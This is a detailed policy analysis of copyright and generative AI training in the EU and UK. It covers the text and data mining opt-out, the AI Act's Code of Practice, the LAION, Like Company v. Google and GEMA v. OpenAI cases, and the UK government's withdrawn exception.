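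Courts have not settled whether the Article 4 exception covers training AI models. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled on song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. It held that the exception covers copies made to assemble a training set but not those made in training the model, according to the summary on Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database. A year later Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's top court, argued that Article 4 usually covers training if access was lawful, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten*.

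### What the AI Act added

The AI Act is mainly a product safety law, but two of the duties in Article 53 concern copyright. They apply to companies that put general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, on the EU market. Each company must have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training.

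The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025 and described it in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026). Under the template, a developer names its crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), says when they ran, and lists the large public datasets it used. It also lists the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

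A national newspaper can probably learn from this whether a developer scraped its site, though not which articles it took. A photographer with a small website probably cannot, because the site will fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders' questions about particular domains but does not require them to. The proposed US TRAIN Act would go much further by letting rightsholders subpoena developers.

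### Models trained outside the EU

A company that crawls the web from servers in Virginia and trains its model in Texas makes its copies in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so EU law may not govern those copies. If it does not, the company does not need the Article 4 exception, and an opt-out, which only makes that exception unavailable, has no legal effect on the company.

Lawmakers tried to close this gap by tying the AI Act's duty to the sale of the model in Europe rather than to the copying. According to a recital, the duty applies wherever the training took place, so that no company gains an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

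Developers reasonably object that a recital can help to interpret a law but cannot create a duty. The binding text requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which may impose no obligations on a company that copied nothing in the EU. The best reply, also reasonable, is that Article 53 specifically mentions opt-outs and would miss most of the leading models if it applied only to those trained in Europe.

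Developers do not want to train a separate model for Europe, so if the recital is right, a French publisher's opt-out also affects the models they sell in the United States. OpenAI's Lehane had asked the US government to resist this kind of foreign rule.

Judges may also apply copyright law itself to training outside the EU. On 31 July 2026 the Munich court LG München I issued an order against copying songs in the United States to train the music generator Suno (*Endurteil v. 31.07.2026*, 2026). The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also examines whether EU copyright can protect works against training abroad.

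### The drafts of the Code of Practice

The Act does not say in detail what a copyright policy must contain. A voluntary Code of Practice does, which independent experts drafted between autumn 2024 and July 2025 with comments from companies, rightsholders and others. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while any other company must show this in another way.

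The second draft of the copyright chapter had eleven measures, along with performance indicators for checking them. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Alexander Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, the law professors in charge of the chapter, cut the measures to six and removed the separate indicators (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025). The final version has five measures.

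The final Code contains no commitment on datasets that a developer gets from someone else. The first draft included a commitment to carry out reasonable copyright due diligence before using such a dataset. The third draft included only a commitment to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the collector's crawlers had obeyed robots.txt, a file in which website owners list the pages that crawlers should avoid. It explicitly did not require developers to check individual works.

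Elsewhere the experts made the final wording firmer.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as pirate sites | Reasonable efforts to keep crawlers off them | Keep crawlers off them |
| Later versions of robots.txt | Follow any of them | Follow those shown to be workable for AI companies and rightsholders |
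| Other opt-out formats | Best efforts to comply | Comply, once a standards body has adopted them or an EU process has agreed on them |
| Other people's datasets | Reasonable efforts to ask about robots.txt | Nothing |
| Infringing output | Reasonable efforts to limit memorisation that causes it repeatedly | Technical safeguards against it |
| Summary of the copyright policy | Encouraged to publish | Encouraged to publish |

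The Code's rule on pirate sites has a large gap because it covers only web crawling. Anthropic and Meta got most of their pirated books by downloading whole collections, often by torrent, which is not crawling. A company that did the same today would still break copyright law in the EU, since it would lack the lawful access that Article 4 requires, but it could do so without breaking the Code's rule.

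Rightsholders and developers were both unhappy with the code. A broad coalition of European authors, publishers and music companies said that no code at all would be better than the third draft. When Google agreed to sign, it warned that departures from EU copyright law could slow the development of AI in Europe. The drafters gave rightsholders firmer promises on crawling and output, and they dropped the requirement that developers ask where other people's datasets came from.

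### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed every chapter that applies to them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that he said went well beyond the Act, but did not mention copyright, so it is unclear how much copyright influenced the decision. Meta avoided the Code's specific promises, but it still has to obey Article 53 and must persuade the Commission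 in some other way that it does.

Signing is not a heavy commitment either. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

### The LAION case

In the second half of 2021, the German non-profit association LAION downloaded a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke from the website of the stock agency that sells his work. LAION was building a free dataset covering 5.85 billion images. It started with an American list of web addresses and descriptions, downloaded each image, and used software to check that the description matched. The finished dataset contains links and descriptions but no images, according to a court notice translated in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). Developers have used it to train image generators.

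The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued over the single download, and much of the case has been about whether that prohibition, though clear to a human reader, was also machine-readable.

The Hamburg trial court dismissed the suit in September 2024 because LAION was doing research. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the court also suggested in passing that a reservation in ordinary language may count as machine-readable. On 10 December 2025 the appeal court disagreed with that suggestion, although LAION won again. According to the press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), the appeal court treated the agency's reservation as Kneschke's own but held that the reservation lacked the machine-readable form the law requires. A program had to be able to interpret the reservation and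 act on it automatically, and Kneschke had not shown that any program could have done so in 2021.

Paul Keller, in Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), points out that this ruling gives little guidance on reservations made today. The court judged by the technology of 2021, before chatbots that can read a website's terms were widely available. On its reasoning, the same sentence might be a valid opt-out now even if it was not in 2021. A company that sells a model for summarising contracts would also have difficulty arguing that its crawlers cannot understand a ban on bots.

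Developers can reply that reading robots.txt takes almost no computation, while running a language model over the terms of every website would be slow, expensive and error-prone. The agency's sentence did not mention mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban on bots covered mining. LAION told the appeal court that a reservation should count only if software can find, understand and classify it without such errors.

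Other courts have disagreed about what form an opt-out must take. An Amsterdam court held in 2024 that software must in practice be able to detect and process an opt-out. A Danish court held in October 2025 that a ban in a policy on a public web page could be enough. Neither case was about AI training.

The Hamburg appeal court also agreed that LAION could rely on the research exception, which has no opt-out. Commercial developers use the dataset, but no company had decisive influence over LAION. Rightsholders will see this arrangement as the data laundering they complained about to the US Copyright Office. That concern is limited here because a developer that follows LAION's links makes its own copies of the pictures and needs its own permission or exception for them.

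Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not mining, since mining requires large quantities of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of mining, according to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the EU's top court. The trade news service MLex thought a referral likely, according to Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026). The court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

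### Too many formats

A court can decide whether one opt-out was good enough, but it cannot write a standard. The obvious candidate is robots.txt, which nearly all crawlers can read, but it applies to a website rather than to a particular work. Kneschke could not edit the agency's file, and a novelist cannot edit the robots.txt of a site that posts a chapter without permission. Metadata inside the image or e-book travels with the work, but people who copy files often strip it out.

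The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been trying to agree on a vocabulary for AI preferences that would work with robots.txt. Keller, one of the editors, wrote in December 2025 that the work had largely stalled. The latest draft defined only two terms, one for training large models and one for search, and the group was not close to agreeing on either.

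Companies meanwhile published their own vocabularies. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, launched one in September 2025 that distinguishes between training, search and feeding pages to a chatbot. In December a group backed mainly by American online publishers released Really Simple Licensing, which can also include a price. At least four other schemes exist. Keller fears that without an open standard, opt-outs will lead to a new layer of middlemen who charge for access to the web, though publishers who want to be paid may be less worried about this.

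The Commission began consulting on a list of approved opt-out formats in late 2025. In July 2026 it told the Parliament that the process was still going on and that it was finishing a study of a central register where rightsholders could record opt-outs. Software would recognise a registered work by its digital fingerprint, wherever the file appeared. Such a register would help Kneschke more than anything in the Code does. For now, robots.txt is the only format the Code names, so rightsholders who use another format benefit little from developers having signed it.

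### The Parliament's resolution and the review

On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution saying that current law does not deal adequately with the licensing of works for generative AI. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, the Parliament's official summary, says that members wanted an additional legal framework for licensing, more transparency and fair pay for rightsholders. Axel Voss, a German conservative, drafted the report behind the resolution. Cultural groups welcomed the vote (Szczepanski, *AI and copyright*, 2026), while technology companies warned that stricter rules would burden European firms (Brussels Signal, *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP’s report on AI and copyright*, 2026).

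The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose EU legislation. Its reply in July was friendly but cautious. The Commission is preparing a review of the 2019 directive, including the mining exceptions. It promised to "explore the need" for changes to copyright law and for measures that make licensing easier, but it did not promise a bill.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association that had signed the 2018 letter, wants the exception left unchanged. Germany's governing parties have agreed that authors should receive fair pay when the use of their works is necessary to develop generative AI. Bitkom (2026) argues that a duty to pay on those terms cannot apply to web-scale training, because a developer needs the whole collection but no individual work in it. The authors who sued Anthropic had used the same fact against the company. On Bitkom's reading almost no author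 would be paid, which is unlikely to be what the parties meant.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, gained its full powers in August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Office's powers also cover companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta and xAI. The Act does not require the Office to check individual works. It can penalise a company for having no opt-out policy, but a photographer who wants a picture removed or a fee paid must still go to court.

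### Research that Meta paid for

In September 2026, as the Commission was preparing its review, the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, published *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), an economic study of data mining rules. According to its first footnote, Meta supported the project financially, and the lead author alone is responsible for any errors. Bartłomiej Biga is an associate professor at Krakow University of Economics.

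Biga compares the EU's opt-out with a more liberal rule that lets developers mine anything and a stricter opt-in rule that requires a licence for every work. In his central scenario, unrestricted mining would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035. An opt-out would preserve €942 billion of that compared with an opt-in, or 79%, and he calls the remaining €258 billion the price of letting creators reserve their rights. He recommends keeping the opt-out and making it clear and machine-readable.

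Much of his reasoning is sound. If a developer needed a separate licence for each of billions of works, finding and paying the owners would cost more than most of the works are worth, and any owner could hold out. He also admits that no rule is best for both sides. By his own figures, the most liberal rule would produce more growth than the one he prefers, so he did not simply back the rule that would give Meta the most freedom.

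The large numbers are less convincing. They depend on Biga's assumption that an opt-in rule would slow down AI substantially. Europeans also use models trained in America, so a ban on unlicensed training in Europe would not by itself deprive them of AI. The loss would be much larger if the EU applied the rule to imported models, as the AI Act does with opt-outs, and developers then withdrew them. Either way, the estimate depends more on what American companies would do than on European copyright.

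The study also leaves out what models produce. Creators keep their rights over infringing output, as Biga says, but those rights don't protect them from market dilution, the harm that worried Judge Chhabria in the Meta case. The €258 billion is therefore the cost of the opt-out before subtracting any gains to creators and readers.

The comparison favours the opt-out because the only alternative it considers is licensing every work individually. The European Parliament had asked for easier voluntary licensing and fair pay, which could be arranged through a collective fee with far lower transaction costs.

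Biga also argues that mandatory fees now would stifle a young industry, and that changing the rules after companies have invested would be a "regulatory shock". Each argument is reasonable alone, but if both are accepted, there would never be a time when lawmakers could require developers to pay.

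## Like Company v. Google: chatbot answers before the EU's top court

Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over answers from its Gemini chatbot. The case is the first about generative AI before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the court his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General are independent advisers who propose a solution before the judges deliberate. Szpunar advised that a chatbot may repeat the facts in a news article it finds online, but may not get around a paywall to reach the article or follow its wording so closely that readers no longer need it. He also wrote that training on protected works is generally lawful, although he thought this case did not raise the question.

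### Dolphins at Lake Balaton

Like Company runs several free Hungarian news sites, and its advertising income depends on the number of visitors. On 21 July 2023 one of the sites reported that the singer Kozsó still dreamed of keeping dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. A pool with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres. Gemini also described critics of the plan. The article had mentioned neither a pool nor the critics.

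Like Company says that Google infringed its rights repeatedly between June 2023 and May 2024. It relies on the press publishers' right, which Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive created, rather than on copyright in the articles. Online services need a publisher's permission to copy its press publications or make them available to the public, even if the journalists own the copyright. The right does not cover hyperlinks or "individual words or very short extracts". It lasts for two years, counted from the January after publication, so it stopped protecting the dolphin article at the end of 2025, though Like Company can still sue over earlier use.

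The Hungarian court paused the lawsuit and put four questions to the CJEU, which the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) sets out. In simpler words, they are:

1. Does a chatbot communicate an article to the public if it displays text that partly matches the article and is long enough to be protected? Does it matter that the chatbot only predicts the next word?
2. Does training a language model reproduce the works it is trained on?
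3. If so, does the text and data mining exception allow it?
4. If a user asks about an article and the answer displays some or all of it, has the chatbot's provider reproduced the article?

The CJEU only interprets EU law. The Hungarian court will then apply that interpretation to decide who wins, and other national courts facing the same question must follow it too.

### What the parties argued

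Like Company argued that publishers' consent is necessary for anything longer than a headline. It had agreed to appear in search results, but said this agreement did not cover chatbot summaries of its articles.

Google replied that the answer did not make the article available to a new public, because anyone on the internet could already read it. It also argued that the answer fell below the threshold for protection, and that the exceptions for temporary copies and for text and data mining would cover any copying. It added that most of the answer was hallucination, meaning text that the chatbot had made up. This is a good legal argument, since Gemini cannot have copied invented details, such as the pool, from the article. On training, Google said that it had not used any hardware in Hungary, so Hungarian law did not apply.

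The CJEU heard the case on 10 March 2026, the day the European Parliament voted for its resolution on AI and copyright. The hearing lasted six hours, according to the Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* records that Like Company also complained at the hearing about AI Overviews and AI Mode, which put AI-written answers in Google Search. The Commission and several member states also presented arguments, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*. Courthouse News reporter Eunseo Hong wrote that one judge asked whether Google accepted that models might memorise text. Google's lawyer replied that nobody could completely rule this out, but that there was no evidence the model had reproduced specific articles in this case.

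Google also funded *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio and Guadamuz, 2026), as Meta had funded the Lisbon Council's study of mining rules. The paper argued that training does not in itself reproduce works, because it encodes statistical patterns, and that chatbot summaries which paraphrase within the limit for very short extracts fall outside Article 15. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argued that training may involve reproduction and that a public chatbot's output may count as communication to the public. In its *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), the Society, an association of scholars that takes no money from interested parties, called the reference problematic and urged the judges to be cautious. Alexander Peukert, one of the co-authors, had helped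 draft the copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice.

### Why Szpunar would not answer the training questions

The CJEU answers only questions that the national court needs answered to decide its case. Szpunar advised it to reject questions 2 and 3 as hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles, and because the press publishers' right covers only the online use of a publication, which in his view does not include training.

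The first reason is hard to fault. Before the hearing, Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had called the link between the training questions and the facts "spurious at best". The second is easier to dispute. Article 4 lists the press publishers' right among the rights that the mining exception limits, and a publisher could argue that this would be pointless if mining never infringed the right. If Szpunar is correct, publishers cannot use Article 15 against training and have to rely on copyright, which they may need to acquire from their journalists.

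He nevertheless discussed training at length, in case the judges wanted his help, and warned that some of these views were provisional. He concluded that training does involve reproduction, contrary to the main claim of the study Google had paid for. He also considered whether EU law can protect works against training abroad. That question matters to most leading developers, and to the Munich court that ruled on the copying of songs in the United States to train Suno. By contrast, he concluded that Article 15 may regulate chatbot answers without breaching the principle of territoriality.

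### The mining exception and the three-step test

After finding that training copies works, Szpunar considered the wording, context and purpose of the mining exception and concluded that it generally allows this copying. He then checked his conclusion against the three-step test, which comes from the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under the test, an exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightsholder's legitimate interests. He found that training meets all three conditions.

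Rightsholders have a serious argument on each part. They can say that an exception is not special if it lets companies copy most of the public internet, although Article 4 limits the exception to lawfully accessible works whose owners have not opted out.

On normal exploitation, they can point to the training licences that publishers already sell. Schrepel (2026) indexed the opinion point by point in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* and found that Szpunar accepts much of this, acknowledging that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also writes that copyright does not protect against competition as such. Judge Alsup responded to the market dilution argument in much the same way in the Anthropic case, and some of Szpunar's statements about the market cite US district court rulings.

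Prejudice becomes unreasonable when the loss is too great. Szpunar notes that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs, and that a set tariff may work better when such costs are high. The European Parliament wanted something similar, but Article 4 does not provide for a tariff.

Szpunar's conclusion is easier to defend than the American argument that unpaid fees do not count, because a European publisher that would rather sell licences can opt out by reserving its rights and then sell them. But this defence depends on the opt-out working, and Szpunar had little evidence about the money involved. Schrepel counted 34 points in the opinion that contain a claim about the market, 18 of them without any source. Only one includes a figure, a statistic about searches that end without a click, which Google disputes.

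### When an answer infringes

Szpunar thought the case was really about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the chatbot's fetching of current web pages. He accepted that Gemini had presumably used Like Company's articles in this way, and that doing so is an online use of a press publication. RAG may involve copying the whole article, even if the user sees only two sentences. Whether the copying needs permission depends on the circumstances.

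The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two factors, either of which is enough for infringement. The first is that the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around an effective technical barrier such as a paywall. The second is that its answer does more than report facts and recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the user does not need to open the original.

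| How the chatbot reached the article | The answer reports only facts | The answer closely follows the article's expression |
|---|---|---|
| The article was open to everyone | Permitted | Infringes |
| The chatbot got around a paywall | Infringes | Infringes |

A chatbot's close paraphrase can still infringe, because it can reuse an article's form of expression. The threshold is higher for the right to make a publication available to the public, which a chatbot generally infringes only if the article's expression is systematically recognisable across its answers to users' questions. A publisher would therefore need many answers to prove this claim, but Like Company produced only one. The chat logs that OpenAI had to hand over in New York could provide that kind of evidence there.

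The provider, rather than the user, is responsible if infringement is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it. Szpunar thought Google seemed to have suitable measures and that the dolphin answer did not appear to infringe. If the judges agree, Like Company will probably lose, partly because Gemini's answer contained so many errors.

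The test protects the way a publisher tells a story but not its visitor numbers, which leaves much of the harm publishers complain about without a remedy. A reader who gets an accurate summary of the facts from Gemini may never open the article, and Like Company then earns nothing from the advertisements beside it. This limit follows from the rule that nobody owns the news. Szpunar presented the right as protecting the investment in a publication without giving the publisher a monopoly on the facts.

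This explains why the two sides could read the opinion so differently. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as a defeat for the company. Kitson (2026), under the same title, wrote that a ruling against Google could force it to pay for news and help online media survive. A Google spokesman told AFP's *IA* (2026) that the opinion recognised that EU law allows training on publicly accessible information. Google looks less likely to pay substantial fees than Kitson suggests, since it could avoid most of them by having Gemini report only the facts from articles that anyone can read.

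### Can a publisher refuse?

Google had argued that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone implicitly consent to chatbots using them. Szpunar disagreed, Schrepel reports, reasoning that the bots that collect pages for chatbots are not fundamentally different from those that index pages for search engines, and that Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher that blocks them may therefore rank lower in search results, so not blocking them does not show consent.

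A few points later, however, he wrote that publishers are in "a strong bargaining position" because chatbots need news articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel argues that the two passages are inconsistent. A publisher that blocks Google may lose the search traffic that brings most of its readers, while Google can base its answer on another publisher's article. Schrepel adds that five competition authorities have examined the bargaining between publishers and Google since 2020, and that Szpunar cites none of them. Szpunar also does not mention the Commission's own investigation, which it had opened eleven months earlier.

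The criticism is persuasive in Google's case but less so for developers without a search engine, because publishers can block their bots without losing search traffic. The opinion could therefore give publishers some power over OpenAI or Anthropic but much less over Google. Google says it offers publishers many controls, including a way to object to the use of their content. How far those controls protect a publisher's place in search results is a matter for competition law as much as copyright.

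### The Munich court and the memorised lyrics

A chatbot can also reproduce a text without retrieving it, if its model has memorised it. GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs largely intact. On 11 November 2025 the court held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. OpenAI objected that a model holds only numerical parameters, but the court thought it enough that the lyrics could be made perceptible again by technical means. It also held OpenAI responsible for the output, since users had asked only simple questions. A week earlier, an English judge had ruled that an image generator was not a copy.

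The Munich court and Szpunar agree that training involves copying and that the provider can be liable for its chatbot's output. They disagree about the text and data mining exception. The court refused to apply it to memorised lyrics because, in its view, memorising them goes beyond analysis and harms the songwriters' interests.

Atilla-Aydın (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the Munich ruling for treating an unintended side effect of training as infringement. On this view, memorisation is an error that courts should deal with when it appears in the output, and anyone claiming that training fails the three-step test must prove unreasonable harm with economic evidence. The argument works well for a song that the model recites once in a million attempts, but less well for lyrics that it prints on request. Article 4 also lets developers keep copies only for as long as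 mining requires, but a company may sell a model for years after training it.

The difference matters most for the remedy. If only the output infringes, OpenAI can add a filter that blocks the lyrics. If the model is a copy, a court could order the company to stop using or distributing it until the lyrics are removed, which may require retraining. A filter is little help to developers that publish their models' weights, as Meta has done with Llama, because users can run the model without the filter.

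The Munich judgment was not final when the court issued it. An appeal would go to the city's higher regional court, which could refer the question to the CJEU. *Like Company* is a poor case for settling that question, because Szpunar found no evidence that the publisher's articles were in the training data.

### What the judges could decide

The CJEU was still deliberating in late November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. AFP expected a judgment within about six months of the Advocate General's opinion and noted that the judges usually follow such opinions but do not have to. The main possibilities for developers are these.

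| Judgment | Training on news | Retrieving news |
|---|---|---|
| The judges adopt the whole opinion, including its remarks on training | Free unless the publisher opts out | Free if the article is open and the answer gives only facts |
| They adopt his test for answers and do not discuss training | Unsettled; German courts can keep following Munich | The same |
| They hold that retrieval always needs consent | Unsettled | Needs a licence |
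| They accept Google's view that answers like Gemini's reproduce nothing | Unsettled | Mostly free |

The second outcome is the most likely, because Szpunar recommended it. Developers would then know more about retrieval than about training. They could cite his remarks on training in a national court, but the judge could disagree. The LAION dispute would be a more suitable case on the mining exception, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may refer it to the CJEU in December.

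Training and retrieval are only partial substitutes. A model that finished training in the spring has no information about this morning's interest rate decision, so a developer has to retrieve a source to answer questions about it. If every retrieval needed consent, the developer would have to buy licences, use sources that permit retrieval, or send the user to a link. For questions about the history of interest rates, a trained model may do nearly as well without retrieval, so a strict rule on retrieval would encourage developers to rely more on training. The press publishers' right would also not cover articles more than about two or three years old, though copyright would still protect them.

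Szpunar's test would instead push developers towards retrieval, because retrieval makes the test easier to follow. When a chatbot retrieves an article, its software has the text and can compare the answer with it before the user sees anything. If the model has memorised the article, the developer first has to work out which of the billions of documents in its training data the answer resembles.

Publishers could respond by putting more articles behind paywalls, since a chatbot that gets around a paywall infringes even if it reports only the facts. This would suit a newspaper that already relies on subscriptions, but it would not help Like Company much, because its sites are free and it earns money only when people visit them.

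## The UK's withdrawn exception and Getty v. Stability AI

The United Kingdom left the European Union before it had to adopt the 2019 copyright directive, so British law has no exception for commercial text and data mining. In December 2024 the government proposed one, with an opt-out like the EU's, as its preferred option. Musicians, authors and publishers campaigned against it, and in March 2026 ministers withdrew their support without choosing an alternative. Meanwhile, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, a London company, over an image generator trained on Getty's photographs. Getty lost on copyright, but the judge did not decide whether the training was lawful because Getty could not show that any of it had happened in Britain.

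### The 2014 rule and the 2022 plan

The UK's 2014 exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, and the Intellectual Property Office tells researchers that they still have to buy subscriptions to the material they mine. Some developers have argued that a separate exception for temporary copies covers part of AI training. It applies to copies that are transient or incidental and have no economic significance of their own, such as those a browser keeps while displaying a page. A dataset that a company stores and reuses for each new model does not fit that description.

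In June 2022 the Intellectual Property Office announced that it would extend the mining exception to any purpose, including commercial ones. Rightsholders would have had no opt-out, though they could still have charged for access. Music companies and publishers objected, and a House of Lords committee called the plan misguided in January 2023. Weeks later the minister George Freeman told MPs that the government would not go ahead. Officials then asked developers and rightsholders to agree on a voluntary code, but in February 2024 the government admitted that the two groups had failed to reach an agreement.

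### The 2024 consultation

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 consulted the public from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 on four options:

- leave the law alone
- require licences in all cases, make developers disclose what they train on, and apply British rules to models trained abroad
- allow mining for any purpose, with no opt-out
- allow mining for any purpose unless the rightsholder opts out, and make developers disclose what they train on

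Ministers preferred the last option. It closely followed Article 4 of the EU directive, though the government hoped to be clearer than the EU about which forms of opt-out would count.

### What the developers asked for

According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which quotes many of the consultation responses, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the broad exception with no opt-out, which went further than ministers were offering. OpenAI said it had been able to invest in the United States because fair use protects AI development there, and that similar legal certainty in Britain would let companies commit billions of pounds. OpenAI overstated how certain American law was. It was defending its own training in a New York court at the time, and Judge Bibas ruled against Ross in the month the consultation closed. Anthropic said a broad exception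 would also improve safety, reduce bias and help competition.

OpenAI also objected that the opt-out would require it to check before each training run whether anyone had newly reserved their rights, creating "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining". Several other developers said that if opting out were easy, so many rightsholders would do it that the exception would achieve little.

Google supported a modified version of the opt-out, said rightsholders could already use robots.txt to opt out, and asked for a separate exception for research. The trade body techUK reported that some of its members saw the opt-out as the "minimum bar necessary" to remain competitive. RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, said the opt-out could work with the right safeguards. In the United States, RELX had sided with Thomson Reuters against Ross.

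The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, wanted the broad exception. It argued that the other options would entrench the technology giants' advantage, because small companies find it harder to license data or move their training abroad.

### Meetings and investment

British ministers' published lists of meetings with outside organisations show that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary until September 2025, had dinner with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in March and April 2025, soon after the consultation closed. The entries are very brief, so they are poor evidence of whether anyone discussed copyright.

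Ministers also met creative, media and AI companies and academics together at three roundtables between July and September 2025, according to the UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025). Working groups of more than 50 experts, including developers and collecting societies, met that November and December.

In the same period the government signed legally non-binding memorandums of understanding with two of the companies that had asked it to change the law. The one with Anthropic, signed on 14 February 2025, eleven days before the consultation closed, was about using the company's models in public services. A similar one with OpenAI followed on 21 July and mentioned possible investment in British data centres. In September, during President Trump's state visit, Microsoft promised to spend £22 billion in Britain by 2028.

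The companies made these promises while British copyright law stayed as it was, and the government later moved away from what they wanted. Although the timing could suggest that the companies promised investment in exchange for a change in the law, the promises are better evidence that companies will invest in Britain without an exception.

### The campaign against the opt-out

On the day the consultation closed, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios. The track titles spelled out the message that the government must not legalise music theft to benefit AI companies. National newspapers ran a shared campaign on their front pages. In May 2025 more than 400 musicians, writers and other artists, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Kazuo Ishiguro, signed a letter asking the prime minister to support peers who wanted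 developers to disclose their training data.

The campaigners objected to the principle of an opt-out and to how it would work. UK Music, the industry's umbrella body, said that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators and other individual creators, said that one person could not opt out large numbers of works. Many people used a template response to argue that small creators were the least likely to opt out and the most vulnerable to competition from AI.

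The Society of Authors complained that the proposal was already harming the market, because a developer that expects a free exception has a reason to put off buying a licence. The Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had already licensed content to AI companies or were discussing doing so.

The government received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online form and the rest by email. Its December 2025 count included only the online responses, and it added the emails in March 2026.

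| Option | Online responses only | Online and email |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 10% |
| Licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Mining with an opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| Mining with no opt-out | 0.5% | The lowest of the four |

People chose whether to respond to the consultation, so the responses do not measure public opinion as a poll would. Most respondents were creators or worked in the creative industries, and just under a third of the responses followed templates that campaigners had written. But the templates do not explain the support for requiring licences in all cases. Even if every template response had asked for this and the government had excluded them all, about 70% of the remaining responses would still have asked for it.

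Many of the 81% wanted little new copyright law. They thought existing law already required a licence, and supported that option because its transparency rules would help them enforce that requirement. The campaign therefore largely defended the status quo, which is easier than winning a change in the law.

### What Parliament required

The dispute moved to Parliament because the government had a bill on data going through it. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they had used. The Lords backed one version on 12 May 2025 by 272 votes to 125. The House of Commons, where the government has a majority, removed it on the ground that it would cost public money. The Lords sent back new versions, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses in what the law firm Wiggin called drawn-out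 "ping-pong".

The Lords gave way in June in return for reporting requirements for the government. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 places no duty on developers, but it required the government to publish, by 18 March 2026, an economic assessment of all four options and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development. The report had to make proposals on technical standards, developers' access to data, transparency, licensing and enforcement, and to consider models developed abroad. Ministers also had to give Parliament a progress statement, which they did on 15 December 2025.

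Kidron and her allies did not get the disclosure rule they wanted. But after the consultation had gone badly, the Act required ministers, by a fixed date, to publicly examine the case for the option they preferred.

### Why ministers dropped their preference

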